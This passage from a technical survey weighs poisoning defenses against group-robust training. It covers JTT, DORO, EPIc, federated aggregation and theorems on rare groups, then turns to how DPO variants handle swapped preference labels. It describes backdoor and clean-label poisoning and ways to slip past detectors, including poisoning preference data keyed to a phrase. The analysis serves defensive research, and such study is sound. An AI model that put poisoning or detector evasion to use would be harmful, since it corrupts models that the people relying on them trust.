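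The theorem then concerns one random poison and one random member of the legitimate group. Suppose their probabilities are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. For any δ between 0 and 1, the poison has the higher loss with probability above 1 − δ if

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − δ) − 1) · (μ_c − μ_p)/2

The proof uses the midpoint between the two averages:

1. Cross-entropy falls as the probability rises, so the poison has the higher loss whenever its probability is the lower of the two.
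2. This is certain to happen if the poison's probability is below the midpoint and the legitimate example's is above it.
3. Let D be half the distance between the averages. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far to one side of its average, shows that each of these events has a probability of at least D²/(σ² + D²).
4. The examples are independent, so both events happen with a probability of at least the square of that fraction. Setting the square to at least 1 − δ and solving for σ gives the condition.

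The condition is hard to meet. For δ = 0.05 and a difference of 0.6 between the averages, σ must be below about 0.05. If a model gave 90% of a group a probability of 0.1 and the other 10% a probability of 0.9, σ would be 0.24. A difference of 0.6 is also too large for the groups that matter here. JTT selects examples whose correct label has a probability below 0.5, so a rare group that it selects in full has an average below 0.5. This makes the difference smaller, so σ must be below about 0.04.

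The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Cantelli's inequality allows for the least favorable distributions. If the probabilities were roughly normally distributed with a σ of 0.2, a difference of 0.6 would give the poison the higher loss about 98% of the time, although the theorem guarantees only 48%. The poison may therefore often have the higher loss in practice, even where the theorem's guarantee is weak.

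Under this ordering, any method that gives extra weight to everything above one loss threshold fails, because a threshold low enough to include the rare group will also include the poisons. The researchers conclude that loss-based thresholds cannot separate the two, but a second threshold between them would do so if poisons reliably have higher losses than rare examples. DORO needs the ordering that the theorem establishes, because it trims the highest losses and then gives extra weight to the next highest.

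The paper includes no experiments on DORO. Its performance can't be inferred from the selection rates, which show only that the first model misclassified both kinds of example, not which kind had the higher loss. The theorem also covers only poisons made by switching the labels of examples from the best-fitted group, so it does not guarantee that DORO would work against clean-label poisons or an attacker who starts from a harder group.

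### EPIc and isolated gradients

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues mainly used EPIc, which doesn't rank examples by loss, to study how poisoning defenses affect rare groups. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) developed EPIc to defend against clean-label attacks in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. They found that most of the poisons in such an attack may contribute nothing. In one attack on a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the 500 poisons were needed.

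These effective poisons were not the examples with the highest losses. Dropping high-loss examples during training removed many clean examples but did not eliminate the effective poisons. This is further evidence that the theorem's ordering doesn't extend to clean-label attacks.

EPIc looks at gradients instead. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model during training. An effective poison has to push in almost the same direction as the target image with the attacker's chosen label, so its gradient moves away from those of its own class. Each poison starts from a different image and takes a different path, so effective poisons also end up far from each other. EPIc searches for such isolated examples:

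1. Train on all the data for a few epochs (passes through the data).
2. Compute each example's gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which is cheap to obtain.
3. In each class, choose a set of representative examples so that every other example has a gradient close to one of them. The set contains 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign each example to its nearest representative, and delete any representative that has no other example assigned to it.
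5. Continue training on the rest, and repeat the search every few epochs.

On CIFAR-10, EPIc reduced the success rate of gradient matching, a strong clean-label attack, from 45% to 1%, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so this test could not show how EPIc affects rare classes. A few genuine examples that resemble nothing else in their class may also have isolated gradients. This is likely for waterbirds on land early in training, before the network has learned to recognize them.

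### What EPIc does to rare groups

In tests by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, EPIc removed the rarest group at nearly the same rate as the poisons, and eventually removed most of both. It removed the common groups much more slowly, and landbirds on water at a rate in between.

The researchers again compared three versions. The ideal version never removes a rare example, the standard version is EPIc as designed, and the worst version removes rare examples as early as possible. For these tests they used a random tenth of CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over the three runs for the first two versions:

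| Dataset and attack | Ideal | Standard | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5% | 55.8 ± 6.0% | 50.7% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1 ± 3.0% | 55.3 ± 3.2% | 48.1% |
| Waterbirds, clean-label | 50.2 ± 2.0% | 43.5 ± 7.8% | 44.3% |
| CelebA (10%), backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2% | 40.5 ± 4.5% | 34.8% |

EPIc kept the success rates of the backdoor and the attack on one group below 0.5% in all three versions, including the ideal one, so sparing the rare group did not help the attacker. The clean-label attack succeeded 13.3% of the time in each version. Average accuracy stayed around 94% to 95%, so someone who checked only average accuracy would have seen no problem with the defense.

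The 14-point loss on CelebA is well outside the variation between runs. The differences on Waterbirds are only three to seven points and, with three runs each, could be partly due to chance. But all four differences are in the same direction, which makes the pattern more convincing than any one of them.

The damage on CelebA also shrank as the researchers used more of the dataset:

| Share of CelebA | Ideal | Standard | Difference |
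|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 14.3 |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 2.3 |

The researchers describe the gap as persistent, but on the full CelebA training set it is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. That set has 1,387 images of blond men, and a tenth of it has about 139. When there are more of these images, each is more likely to have a close neighbor, so EPIc may identify fewer of them as isolated. If so, the number of rare examples may matter more than their share of the data.

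The ideal version again differs from having no defense, because it removes common examples while keeping every rare one. This raises the rare group's share of the data and could make the model better on that group than ERM would. On the full CelebA training set, EPIc's worst-group accuracy was 43.6%, within the range of 41% to 47% that ERM reached in the test of the attack on one group. The two experiments used different attacks and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that EPIc did worse than ordinary training on a training set of that size.

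### Defenses in federated learning

In federated learning, users train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. A malicious user can send harmful changes, so some servers replace the usual average with a method that resists outliers. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated 100 users, ten of whom took part in each round. They tested three defenses. One takes the median of the users' changes to each parameter, and another drops the two highest and two lowest changes before averaging. The third, SparseFed, changes fewer than 5% of the parameters at each step. The table shows how far accuracy fell compared with a server that simply averages:

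| Defense | Fall in worst-group accuracy | Fall in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Trimmed average | 45.7 points | 10.6 points |
| SparseFed | 45.4 points | 11.0 points |
| SparseFed with momentum | 42.7 points | 19.0 points |
| The same, rare examples held by 10% of users | 55.1 points | 12.3 points |

(Momentum carries part of each earlier change over into the next step.)

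The median gives the clearest result, because average accuracy rose slightly while worst-group accuracy fell by almost 24 points. The median ignores any change that only a few users propose, and changes that help a rare group may come from only a few users. If 10% of users hold all the rare examples, an average round of ten users includes only one who has any. SparseFed's results varied by more than 20 points between runs, so differences between its three rows mean little. The researchers don't report attack success rates for these defenses, so the table shows how much the defenses hurt rare groups but not how well they protect against attacks.

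### Using both kinds of method together

Combining the two kinds of method seems a natural remedy. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran EPIc first to find suspected poisons, then kept these out of the set to which JTT gives extra copies. The suspects stayed in the training data at their ordinary weight. EPIc marks more examples the longer it runs, so the researchers stopped it at three different points. The test used the backdoor on Waterbirds:

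| EPIc | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% |
| Stopped after 3 epochs | 76.5% | 14.8% |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 73.4% | 6.7% |
| Stopped after 7 epochs | 42.3% | 0.9% |
| Ideal, marking only the poisons | 81.4% | 0.5% |

Bringing the attack success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points and left the rare group worse off than ERM usually does. The researchers conclude that the combination falls short. Stopping after five epochs was more encouraging, as it cut the attack success rate by two thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by less than five points on average. That may be an acceptable compromise for some uses, although worst-group accuracy varied by about seven points between runs. Choosing when to stop would also be difficult in practice, because a user who doesn't know the attack cannot measure its success.

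The last row shows that the two goals are compatible on this dataset if the poisons can be identified. The conflict comes from the signals these methods use. The 2023 workshop version of the paper by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues had a title ending in "Don't Mix". They later changed this to "May Be at Odds", which fits the evidence better.

Group-robust training can also interfere with a defense that removes no training data. STRIP checks for backdoor triggers while the model is in use, by perturbing each input and flagging it if the model's predictions stay unusually confident. On a model trained with JTT, no threshold flagged the images with triggers without also flagging clean ones. The researchers suspect the cause is the strong regularization that JTT needs, which makes the model less confident about every image.

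### Evidence from other defenses

Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) had already found similar side effects in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, which compared several defenses using a new measure of harm to subpopulations. Many of the defenses made models more resistant to poisoning but less fair. The conflict is therefore less likely to be peculiar to EPIc.

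Some newer defenses may have the same problem. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) introduces BaDLoss, which tracks each example's loss during training and removes examples whose losses change abnormally. The paper warns that BaDLoss may remove more examples from minority classes, because losses may be unstable for classes with little training data. It also notes that an informed attacker could design poisons whose losses change like those of clean examples. Tracking losses over time therefore may not avoid the weakness of a single loss threshold.

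Rare classes can also make poisons harder to find. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing detectors on handwritten digits while making nine of the ten classes progressively rarer. The attacker added a trigger to images from the rare classes and labeled them as the common class. When the common class was twice the size of each rare class, a clustering-based detector found 61.8% of the poisons. At 200 times the size, it found 0.1%. A second detector's detection rate fell from 88.1% to zero. The third still found every poison at a ratio of 100 to 1, but it also flagged 84.3% of the clean images.

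Lin and colleagues attribute these failures to statistics computed over whole classes or datasets, which become unreliable when some classes are tiny. Their detector, RPP, examines one example at a time. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger that the model has learned keeps the prediction stable, while predictions for clean images change more. RPP flags examples whose predictions change less than a threshold set using separate clean data.

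This signal might distinguish rare groups from poisons better than loss does. A model's predictions for rare examples are often uncertain, so noise should change them, unlike its predictions for poisons. But the method assumes that a preliminary model has learned the trigger. That assumption may fail if an attacker adds only a few poisons, particularly if the backdoor works only after a method like JTT has given the poisons extra weight.

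*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports more direct evidence that a defense can spare rare examples. Its defense adds a small side branch to the network to absorb whatever is easiest to learn, including the link between trigger and label. The side branch has too little capacity to learn rare classes, so the main network learns them instead. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in which some classes are much rarer than others, accuracy in each class was close to that of a model trained on clean data, with minor decreases in some classes. Like RPP, the defense depends on poisons being easy to learn, so it might also miss poisons as hard to learn as those in the JTT experiments.

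Both of these newer tests concern rare classes, which have their own labels. Waterbirds on land are a rare group inside a common class, and a defense can preserve accuracy in every class while losing such a group. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) comes closer to that problem by searching for abnormal examples within each sensitive subgroup of each class, so a member of a small subgroup only has to resemble the rest of that subgroup. After removing a suspicious set from one subgroup, the method retrains the model and checks its performance on clean validation data, which helps avoid discarding too many good examples. It therefore needs group labels and a validation set that the attacker could not tamper with.

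## What must be known besides the training data

Loss, distance and simple grouping rules can each fail to distinguish a rare group from poison. For some training sets, no method can reliably choose the right model, because the same data could equally well have arisen in two situations that require opposite models.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the training data consists of a common group C and two small components, A and B, which contain the same inputs with opposite labels. In world 1, A is the rare group and B is the poison. In world 2, these roles are swapped. The rare group's share of the clean data is α in both worlds.

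After contamination at rate ε, the rare group makes up (1 − ε)α of the training data. The attacker hides which world it is by adding the same mass of the opposite component. This is possible whenever ε ≥ (1 − ε)α, or

ε/(1 − ε) ≥ α

An attacker who can insert more poisoned examples than the attack needs can make the extra ones ordinary examples from C. The training distribution is then identical in the two worlds, so more data of the same kind cannot help tell them apart.

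A two-class model that is right about an input in A is wrong about the same input in B, so its accuracies on A and B add up to 100%. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore at most 50% in at least one of them. Its average cross-entropy on the rare group is also at least ln 2, or about 0.69, in at least one of them. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it applies to DRO, trimming and every combination of the two.

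The Waterbirds tests of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues come close to this limit. The rarest group has 56 of 4,795 images (α = 1.2%), so an attacker would need 56 poisons, or about 1.15% of the enlarged training set, to reach it. The main tests used 1%, or about 48 poisons, which is enough to contradict 48 of the 56 rare images and leave eight uncontested. No learner could guarantee an accuracy above (8 + 24)/56, or 57%, on that group. On CelebA, where α is 0.85%, a contamination rate of 1% exceeds the limit.

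These figures limit what a method can guarantee for every possible dataset. They don't predict the results of those tests, in which the poisons were not exact copies of rare images with the opposite label. A person could recognize most of the poisons as mislabeled. JTT resisted the backdoor once the researchers kept the poisons out of its selected set, but they had to know which images were poisons, and the training data may not reveal that.

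### Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove a related result about fairness between two groups. Their main measure of unfairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Their adversary may replace each training example with probability ε. It knows the clean distribution, the learner and all the other examples, but it cannot choose which examples to replace, so it is weaker than the adversary in the strong contamination model.

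They construct a problem with only two permitted classifiers. For any learner, there is a clean distribution with minority share α, and an adversary, such that the learner picks the worse classifier with probability at least one half. Compared with the better one, its excesses are at least

excess error ≥ min{ ε/(1 − ε), 2α(1 − α) }

excess unfairness ≥ min{ ε/(2α(1 − α)(1 − ε)), 1 }

The proof also uses two worlds. They differ only at two rare inputs, whose labels and group memberships are swapped between them. The adversary inserts copies of these inputs with the labels and memberships from the other world, which makes the two training distributions identical.

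For small α, the excess unfairness grows roughly as ε/(2α). At ε = 1%, it is at least 0.02 when the groups are equal in size, 0.06 when the minority has 10% of the data, and 0.43 when the minority has 1.2%. With a 1.2% minority, the adversary can force the largest possible gap once ε reaches about 2.3%.

A second theorem shows that, in some problems, the adversary can make the learner return a classifier with the best possible accuracy but an excess unfairness of at least min{ε/(2α), 1}. Monitoring only average accuracy would not reveal this harm. Konstantinov and Lampert prove similar results for equal opportunity, which compares the groups' true positive rates. Those results depend on the share of the data made up of the minority's positive examples, which is even smaller than the minority's overall share.

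They also show these limits are tight up to constant factors. With enough data, a learner that minimizes the observed error plus λ times the observed unfairness comes within order ε + λε/α of the best possible sum, without needing to know ε or α. But the constants matter for very small groups. At ε = 1% and α = 1.2%, the bound on the unfairness term exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to about 0.1 only when ε is around 0.01%, less than a hundredth of the group's share.

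### What randomized classifiers can recover

The theorem requires the learner to return one of the permitted classifiers. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, let it ignore the classifier's answer with some probability and give a random one instead. A learner can then correct a small apparent imbalance between groups by changing a few predictions, without switching to a much worse classifier. The remaining loss of overall accuracy depends on the definition of fairness:

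| Fairness requirement | Accuracy loss an attacker can force |
|---|---|
| Equal share of positive predictions (demographic parity) | order ε |
| Predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies in each group (calibration) | order ε |
| Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) | order √ε |
| Equal true and false positive rates (equalized odds) | constant |
| Equal share of positive predictions that are correct (predictive parity) | constant |
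| Lowest error on the worst group (minimax error) | constant |

The last row is the closest to group DRO. "Constant" means that the loss need not shrink with ε, because the rare group in the hard case can shrink with ε too. The proof for equalized odds takes a group whose share is at most ε and adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. No classifier can then distinguish the group's positives from its negatives. Equalized odds requires equal rates in both groups, so the classifier must do equally badly on the majority, where its error becomes 50%.

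The favorable rows give little reassurance about the rare group. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that under demographic parity, overall accuracy can stay high "despite the signal in Group B being almost entirely washed out", where B is the smaller group. Randomization does not avoid the two-worlds construction, since a random answer on the contested inputs is right only half the time.

### Bounds on ε and α

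A credible upper limit on ε can rule out the construction, or at least limit how much of a rare group an attacker can contradict. If ε is 0.1% and α is 1.2%, the attacker can contradict about 8% of the group, so the contradictions alone cannot push the guaranteed accuracy below about 96%.

An upper limit on ε, the fraction of outliers, has to come from information outside the training data, such as how many contributors an attacker could control. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest having a trusted authority verify a small random subset. If the authority checks 300 random examples and finds no outlier, ε is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that ε is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples with no outlier. This assumes that the authority can recognize an outlier, which is doubtful for clean-label poisons.

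A lower limit on α sets the size of the smallest group the learner must protect. Together, the two limits can sometimes determine what a cluster of similar examples is. A cluster with more than ε of the data cannot be all poison, and one with less than (1 − ε)α cannot be an entire protected group. If (1 − ε)α is greater than ε, every cluster is either large enough to rule out the first possibility or small enough to rule out the second. But this reasoning fails if the clustering merges rare examples with poisons. It also gives the learner a reason to discard any legitimate group smaller than α, so choosing α is partly a decision about who deserves protection.

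In practice, the best settings may be far from the true shares. Zhai and colleagues varied ε on CelebA while keeping α at 0.2. As ε rose, worst-group accuracy first improved and then fell, and both versions of DORO did best at ε = 0.005. They conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. In theory, DORO only needs ε to be at least the true rate, but in these tests, setting it too high lowered both average and worst-group accuracy.

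They then fixed ε at 0.01 and varied α. Both versions did best at α = 0.25, about 30 times the smallest group's share. One likely reason is the small batches. With 400 images in a batch, an α of 0.85% would base each training step on three or four images, and a single outlier among them would have a large effect. The best values also differ widely between datasets, and on COMPAS they were ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5. Knowing the true α therefore helps to judge a guarantee, but it doesn't provide a good value to train with.

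### Moment assumptions

Limits on the variance or higher moments of the clean data make extreme outliers detectable, but they cannot distinguish the two worlds. A and B contain the same inputs, so every moment of the inputs is the same whichever component is genuine. Limits on the loss do not help either, because the loss of a model that favors A in world 1 has the same distribution as the loss of its mirror image in world 2.

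Such assumptions can also make a distant but genuine group look like outliers. If the method assumes a variance of at most 1 in every direction, a group with 1.2% of the data violates the assumption once it lies more than about nine units from the rest. The user can't verify the limit by measuring the variance of the training data, because the measurement includes any outliers.

### Group labels that are missing, wrong or forged

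Reliable group labels would let the learner monitor each group separately, but in Konstantinov and Lampert's construction the adversary forges the group labels in the training data along with the class labels. They cite several methods that can recover a fair model under weaker attacks, where the group labels are noisy or altered but the inputs and class labels are intact.

Some group labels may simply be missing. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, propose a version of group DRO for this case. It considers a set 𝒢 of ways to complete the labels. Each must agree with the known labels and keep every group's share within a margin of a given value. Training then prepares for the worst completion:

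min_θ max_{ĝ ∈ 𝒢} max_g (average loss of the examples that ĝ puts in group g)

If the true completion is in 𝒢, this objective is an upper bound on the group DRO objective with true labels. The method also avoids guessing any individual's group, which Lokhande and colleagues consider important when group membership is sensitive. They report better accuracy on minority groups with no loss of overall accuracy.

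The method has no defense against outliers. If the learner knows only that one group makes up 6% of the 100-example illustration, the worst-case assignment of group labels fills that group with the six highest-loss examples. The poisons then get 67% of the weight, as under CVaR with α = 0.06. If three of the rare examples have known group labels, they take three of the six places, and the poisons' weight falls only to 50%.

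One must also know or estimate the group shares. They can be estimated from the labeled examples if labels are missing completely at random. That assumption can fail in the case that motivates Lokhande and colleagues, where people withhold their group for privacy, because members of some groups may do so more often. A wider margin allows for this but loosens the bound. Small groups also need precise estimates. The inequality in their proof requires about 74,000 group labels to estimate a share of 1.2% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, although a normal approximation suggests that about 1,800 would be enough.

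### Correcting class labels by their neighbors

Random errors in the class labels are easier to handle, because similar examples usually have the same correct label. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, use this fact to protect methods that retrain only the last layer of an existing network. Like JTT, these methods collect misclassified examples and emphasize them in a second round of training. A better first model doesn't solve the problem of wrong labels, because it predicts the correct label more reliably, so mislabeled examples count as misclassified and fill the set meant for rare groups.

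Their remedy corrects the labels before that step:

1. Compute each example's features with the existing network.
2. Find its k nearest neighbors among the training examples.
3. Replace its label with the majority label of those neighbors.
4. Run the usual two-stage method on the corrected labels.

Suppose 30% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random, and an example's 15 nearest neighbors all truly belong to its class. A majority vote of the neighbors' labels is wrong about 5% of the time. One round of voting was enough in practice, though more noise requires more neighbors. Stromberg and colleagues report state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy over a broad range of noise rates, without using group labels in training.

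They assume that errors are random and equally likely in each class, and that the existing network learned its features from clean data, though they argue that features tend to tolerate label noise anyway. They also keep a clean holdout set. An attacker could defeat the vote among neighbors by placing many similar poisons with the same wrong label close together, so that each one's neighbors confirm its label.

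The vote can also mislabel examples from a rare group. If the network relies on the background, a waterbird on land may have features close to those of many landbirds on land, and their votes will change its correct label to "landbird". The method works best when each class forms a tight cluster in the feature space. Stromberg and colleagues do not use it to correct group labels, because training only on class labels does not push a network to separate the groups within a class into similarly tight clusters.

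### Choosing a model without group labels

Even a training method that uses no group labels needs some way to choose between the models it produces. Zhai and colleagues compared selection by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, with three rules that do not. The table shows worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, with α = 0.2 for the DRO and DORO methods and ε = 0.005 for DORO:

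| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| χ²-DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

Without group labels for validation, CVaR-DORO lost between 27 and 32 points, and ERM has the highest figure in the three right-hand columns. The researchers found none of these selection rules satisfactory. They say the results show that better rules are needed, and do not show that DORO is no better than ERM. Still, DORO would not have helped anyone without those labels here.

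CVaR is a poor guide for choosing a model because it is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, and the model with the lowest bound may not have the lowest worst-group loss. Zhai and colleagues also conclude from a theorem by Hu and colleagues that, without assumptions about the groups, no selection rule is provably better than choosing the model with the highest average accuracy, because for any rule there are groups on which its choice does no better.

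Selecting the model with the lowest CVaR-DORO risk relies on a trimmed validation loss, which ignores the highest 0.5% of losses and averages the highest 20% of the rest. Trimming makes sense if the validation data may contain outliers, but someone must again choose how much to discard. Suppose the 100 examples in the illustration are validation data, and a second model has losses of 0.12 on the common examples, 0.2 on the rare ones and 4.0 on the poisons. This model is clearly better for the rare group. After trimming 4%, its average loss is about 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the original model. Trimming 10% also removes the rare group, and the original model then has the lower average loss, 0.10 compared with 0.12.

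Poisoned validation data can mislead a rule that uses group labels too. Setting aside part of a contaminated dataset for validation does not escape Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem, which applies to anything a learner does with that dataset. A formula by Blum and colleagues shows how exposed small groups are. Contamination can change the measured rate of positive predictions in a group of share α by at most

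ε/((1 − ε)α + ε)

The same calculation limits how far poisons can shift a group's measured accuracy. For a group with 1.2% of the data, the limit is about 8 percentage points at ε = 0.1% and 46 points at ε = 1%. An attacker could use this shift to make a model that has learned the poisons' labels look better than one that has not.

### A small, clean reference set

A reference set that the attacker could not alter can distinguish the two worlds. If A and B differ in every label, one verified example from the contested inputs is enough to identify the genuine component. Konstantinov and Lampert note that their theorem assumes a single dataset of unknown quality. They cite earlier work in which a small trusted dataset greatly improved learning from corrupted data, including in fairness-aware learning.

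The reference set should be balanced between groups. A random sample of 1,000 clean Waterbirds images would contain only about 12 waterbirds on land. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 13 points with 12 examples and 4.6 points with 100. Small differences between models would be hard to detect even with 100 examples, and when dozens of models are compared, the top score is likely to be partly due to luck.

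To balance the reference set, someone must know which groups exist and find members of each. The set may lack groups that nobody thought of, and a learner that discards every pattern absent from the set would discard those groups too. Relying on a balanced set therefore gives up one of the main advantages of CVaR, which needs no list of groups.

A clean set also cannot show that a model has no backdoor. Clean images do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can do well on every group in the set, as the JTT model did on CelebA. A clean set is much better at detecting an attack that lowers a known group's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it contains inputs of that kind.

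## Worst-case weighting and noise in language-model training

Developers of language models also have to decide whether hard training examples deserve more weight or less. Li and colleagues list pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning and alignment of language models among the uses of DRO. The disagreement over weighting is clearest in alignment, which here means training a model to give the answers people prefer. Two published alignment methods use almost the same weighting formula with opposite signs, and the inventors of each describe it as distributionally robust.

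### Preference pairs and swapped labels

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label that records which response a person or another model preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, trains a language model on these pairs without first building a separate model of the reward. For a prompt x with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, it computes a margin:

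m = β · [ log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ]

Here π_θ is the probability that the model gives to a response, π_ref is the same probability under a fixed reference model (usually the model before preference training), and β is a constant. The loss of the pair is ℓ = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). σ(m) can be interpreted as the model's probability that the label is right, so DPO is two-class classification with cross-entropy. The model is equal to the reference at the start of training, so every pair begins with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69.

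A wrong label swaps the two responses, which changes m to −m. If the model gives the correct order a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.1 with the correct label and 2.3 with the wrong one. Tired or inexpert annotators make such errors by accident, and an attacker who can submit ratings could make them on purpose, for example on every prompt that contains a certain phrase.

But people also disagree, and if a minority of users ranks two responses in the opposite order from the majority, its labels look exactly like majority labels that have been swapped. A person can check a Waterbirds label by looking at the photograph, but a preference pair doesn't show whether an unusual label is a mistake or an unusual preference. The problem of two worlds with the same training data can therefore arise in preference data without an attacker.

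### Dr. DPO favors the pairs that already fit

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose "Distributionally Robustifying DPO", or Dr. DPO, to deal with swapped labels. If ℓ_i is the DPO loss of pair i, their loss is

L(θ) = −β′ · log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(−ℓ_i/β′) )

where β′ is a second positive constant. Differentiating the loss gives the weights:

1. The gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the average divided by the average.
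2. The gradient of exp(−ℓ_i/β′) is −(1/β′) · exp(−ℓ_i/β′) · ∇ℓ_i.
3. The factors −β′ and −1/β′ cancel, which leaves ∇L = Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i, with w_i = exp(−ℓ_i/β′) / Σ_j exp(−ℓ_j/β′).

Dr. DPO gives less weight to examples with higher loss, so despite its name it belongs with the outlier-robust methods. It is tilted empirical risk minimization with a negative tilt, t = −1/β′.

The name comes from Wu and colleagues' starting problem, which maximizes over distributions near the training data. But they maximize the log-likelihood, the negative of the loss, so the maximum picks the most favorable distribution. In their example, a clean pair has a loss of 0.1 and a swapped pair has a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the clean pair gets almost all the weight. They call the resulting distribution worst-case, although its average loss is 0.1, compared with 0.55 under equal weights.

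Their main theorem has the same difficulty. They present it as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal distribution with correct labels, but the proof puts an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which is a lower bound on the loss. Chan and colleagues found this weakness in optimistic methods generally. Dr. DPO may still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Methods that guard against a shift in preferences

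Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, address a different problem. A model trained on the preferences of one population may serve another whose preferences differ by region, language or time. One of their two methods, KLDPO, takes the worst case over distributions within a given KL divergence of the data. The resulting weights are

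w_i ∝ exp(ℓ_i/τ)

where τ is a positive constant. This is the Dr. DPO formula with the sign reversed, so the pairs that Dr. DPO discounts most are the ones that KLDPO emphasizes most. A small τ makes the difference extreme. At τ = 0.005, a value that Xu and colleagues use for their larger models, the formula gives a pair about 500 million times the weight of another whose loss is only 0.1 lower.

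Their second method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance and approximates the worst case by ordinary DPO plus a penalty:

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i + ρ · ( (1/n) Σ_i ‖∇_z ℓ_i‖² )^(1/2)

The gradient ∇_z measures how fast the loss changes when the data change. Every pair keeps its ordinary weight in the first term, but high-loss pairs tend to add more to the penalty because the slope of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 1 − e^(−ℓ). This magnitude never exceeds 1, so the effect is much milder than exponential weighting.

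For a simple class of models, the proven bound on the error in WDPO's and KLDPO's parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples. The bound for DPO shrinks faster, in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and KLDPO, but four times as much for DPO. Whether a better analysis could close this gap is an open question.

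If the dataset records who gave each label, group DRO applies directly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this with the DPO loss, drawing one pair at a time and correcting for group size. They also add the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers, which removes the contradiction when a majority and a minority disagree.

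### Three pairs under each rule

Suppose a batch contains one pair with a common preference and a loss of 0.1, one with a genuine minority preference and a loss of 1.5, and one with swapped responses and a loss of 3.0. The table shows each pair's share of the weight. For the group method, the shares are for the worst case over two groups, the majority and the minority.

| Rule | Common | Minority | Swapped |
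|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.3% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 4% | 17% | 78% |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| WDPO, before the penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Group method, swapped pair labeled minority | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Group method, swapped pair labeled majority | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The result in the last row depends on how small the example is. The majority's average loss is 1.55, slightly above the minority's 1.5, so the majority gets all the weight. With nine common pairs instead of one, the majority's average would be 0.39 and the minority pair would get all the weight.

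DPO already pushes harder on pairs that the model gets wrong, so these weights are only part of the effect on training. The push on a pair's margin is proportional to 1 − σ(m). Multiplying the weights by this factor gives the swapped pair 52% of the total push under DPO and 15% under Dr. DPO with β′ = 1. The minority pair's share rises from 43% to 57%, because the product σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is largest at m = 0, where the model favors neither response. Dr. DPO therefore gives the better result here, but only because the swapped pair has the higher loss. If the losses were reversed, the swapped pair would get 57% of the push and the minority pair 15%.

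The difference between the rules is also clear from where training ends. Suppose annotators label the same two responses many times, with 80% of the labels in one order and 20% in the other, and the model is free to choose any probability p for the majority's order. Minimizing each loss gives:

| Rule | Probability of the majority's order |
|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 53% |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 67% |
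| DPO | 80% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 94% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% |

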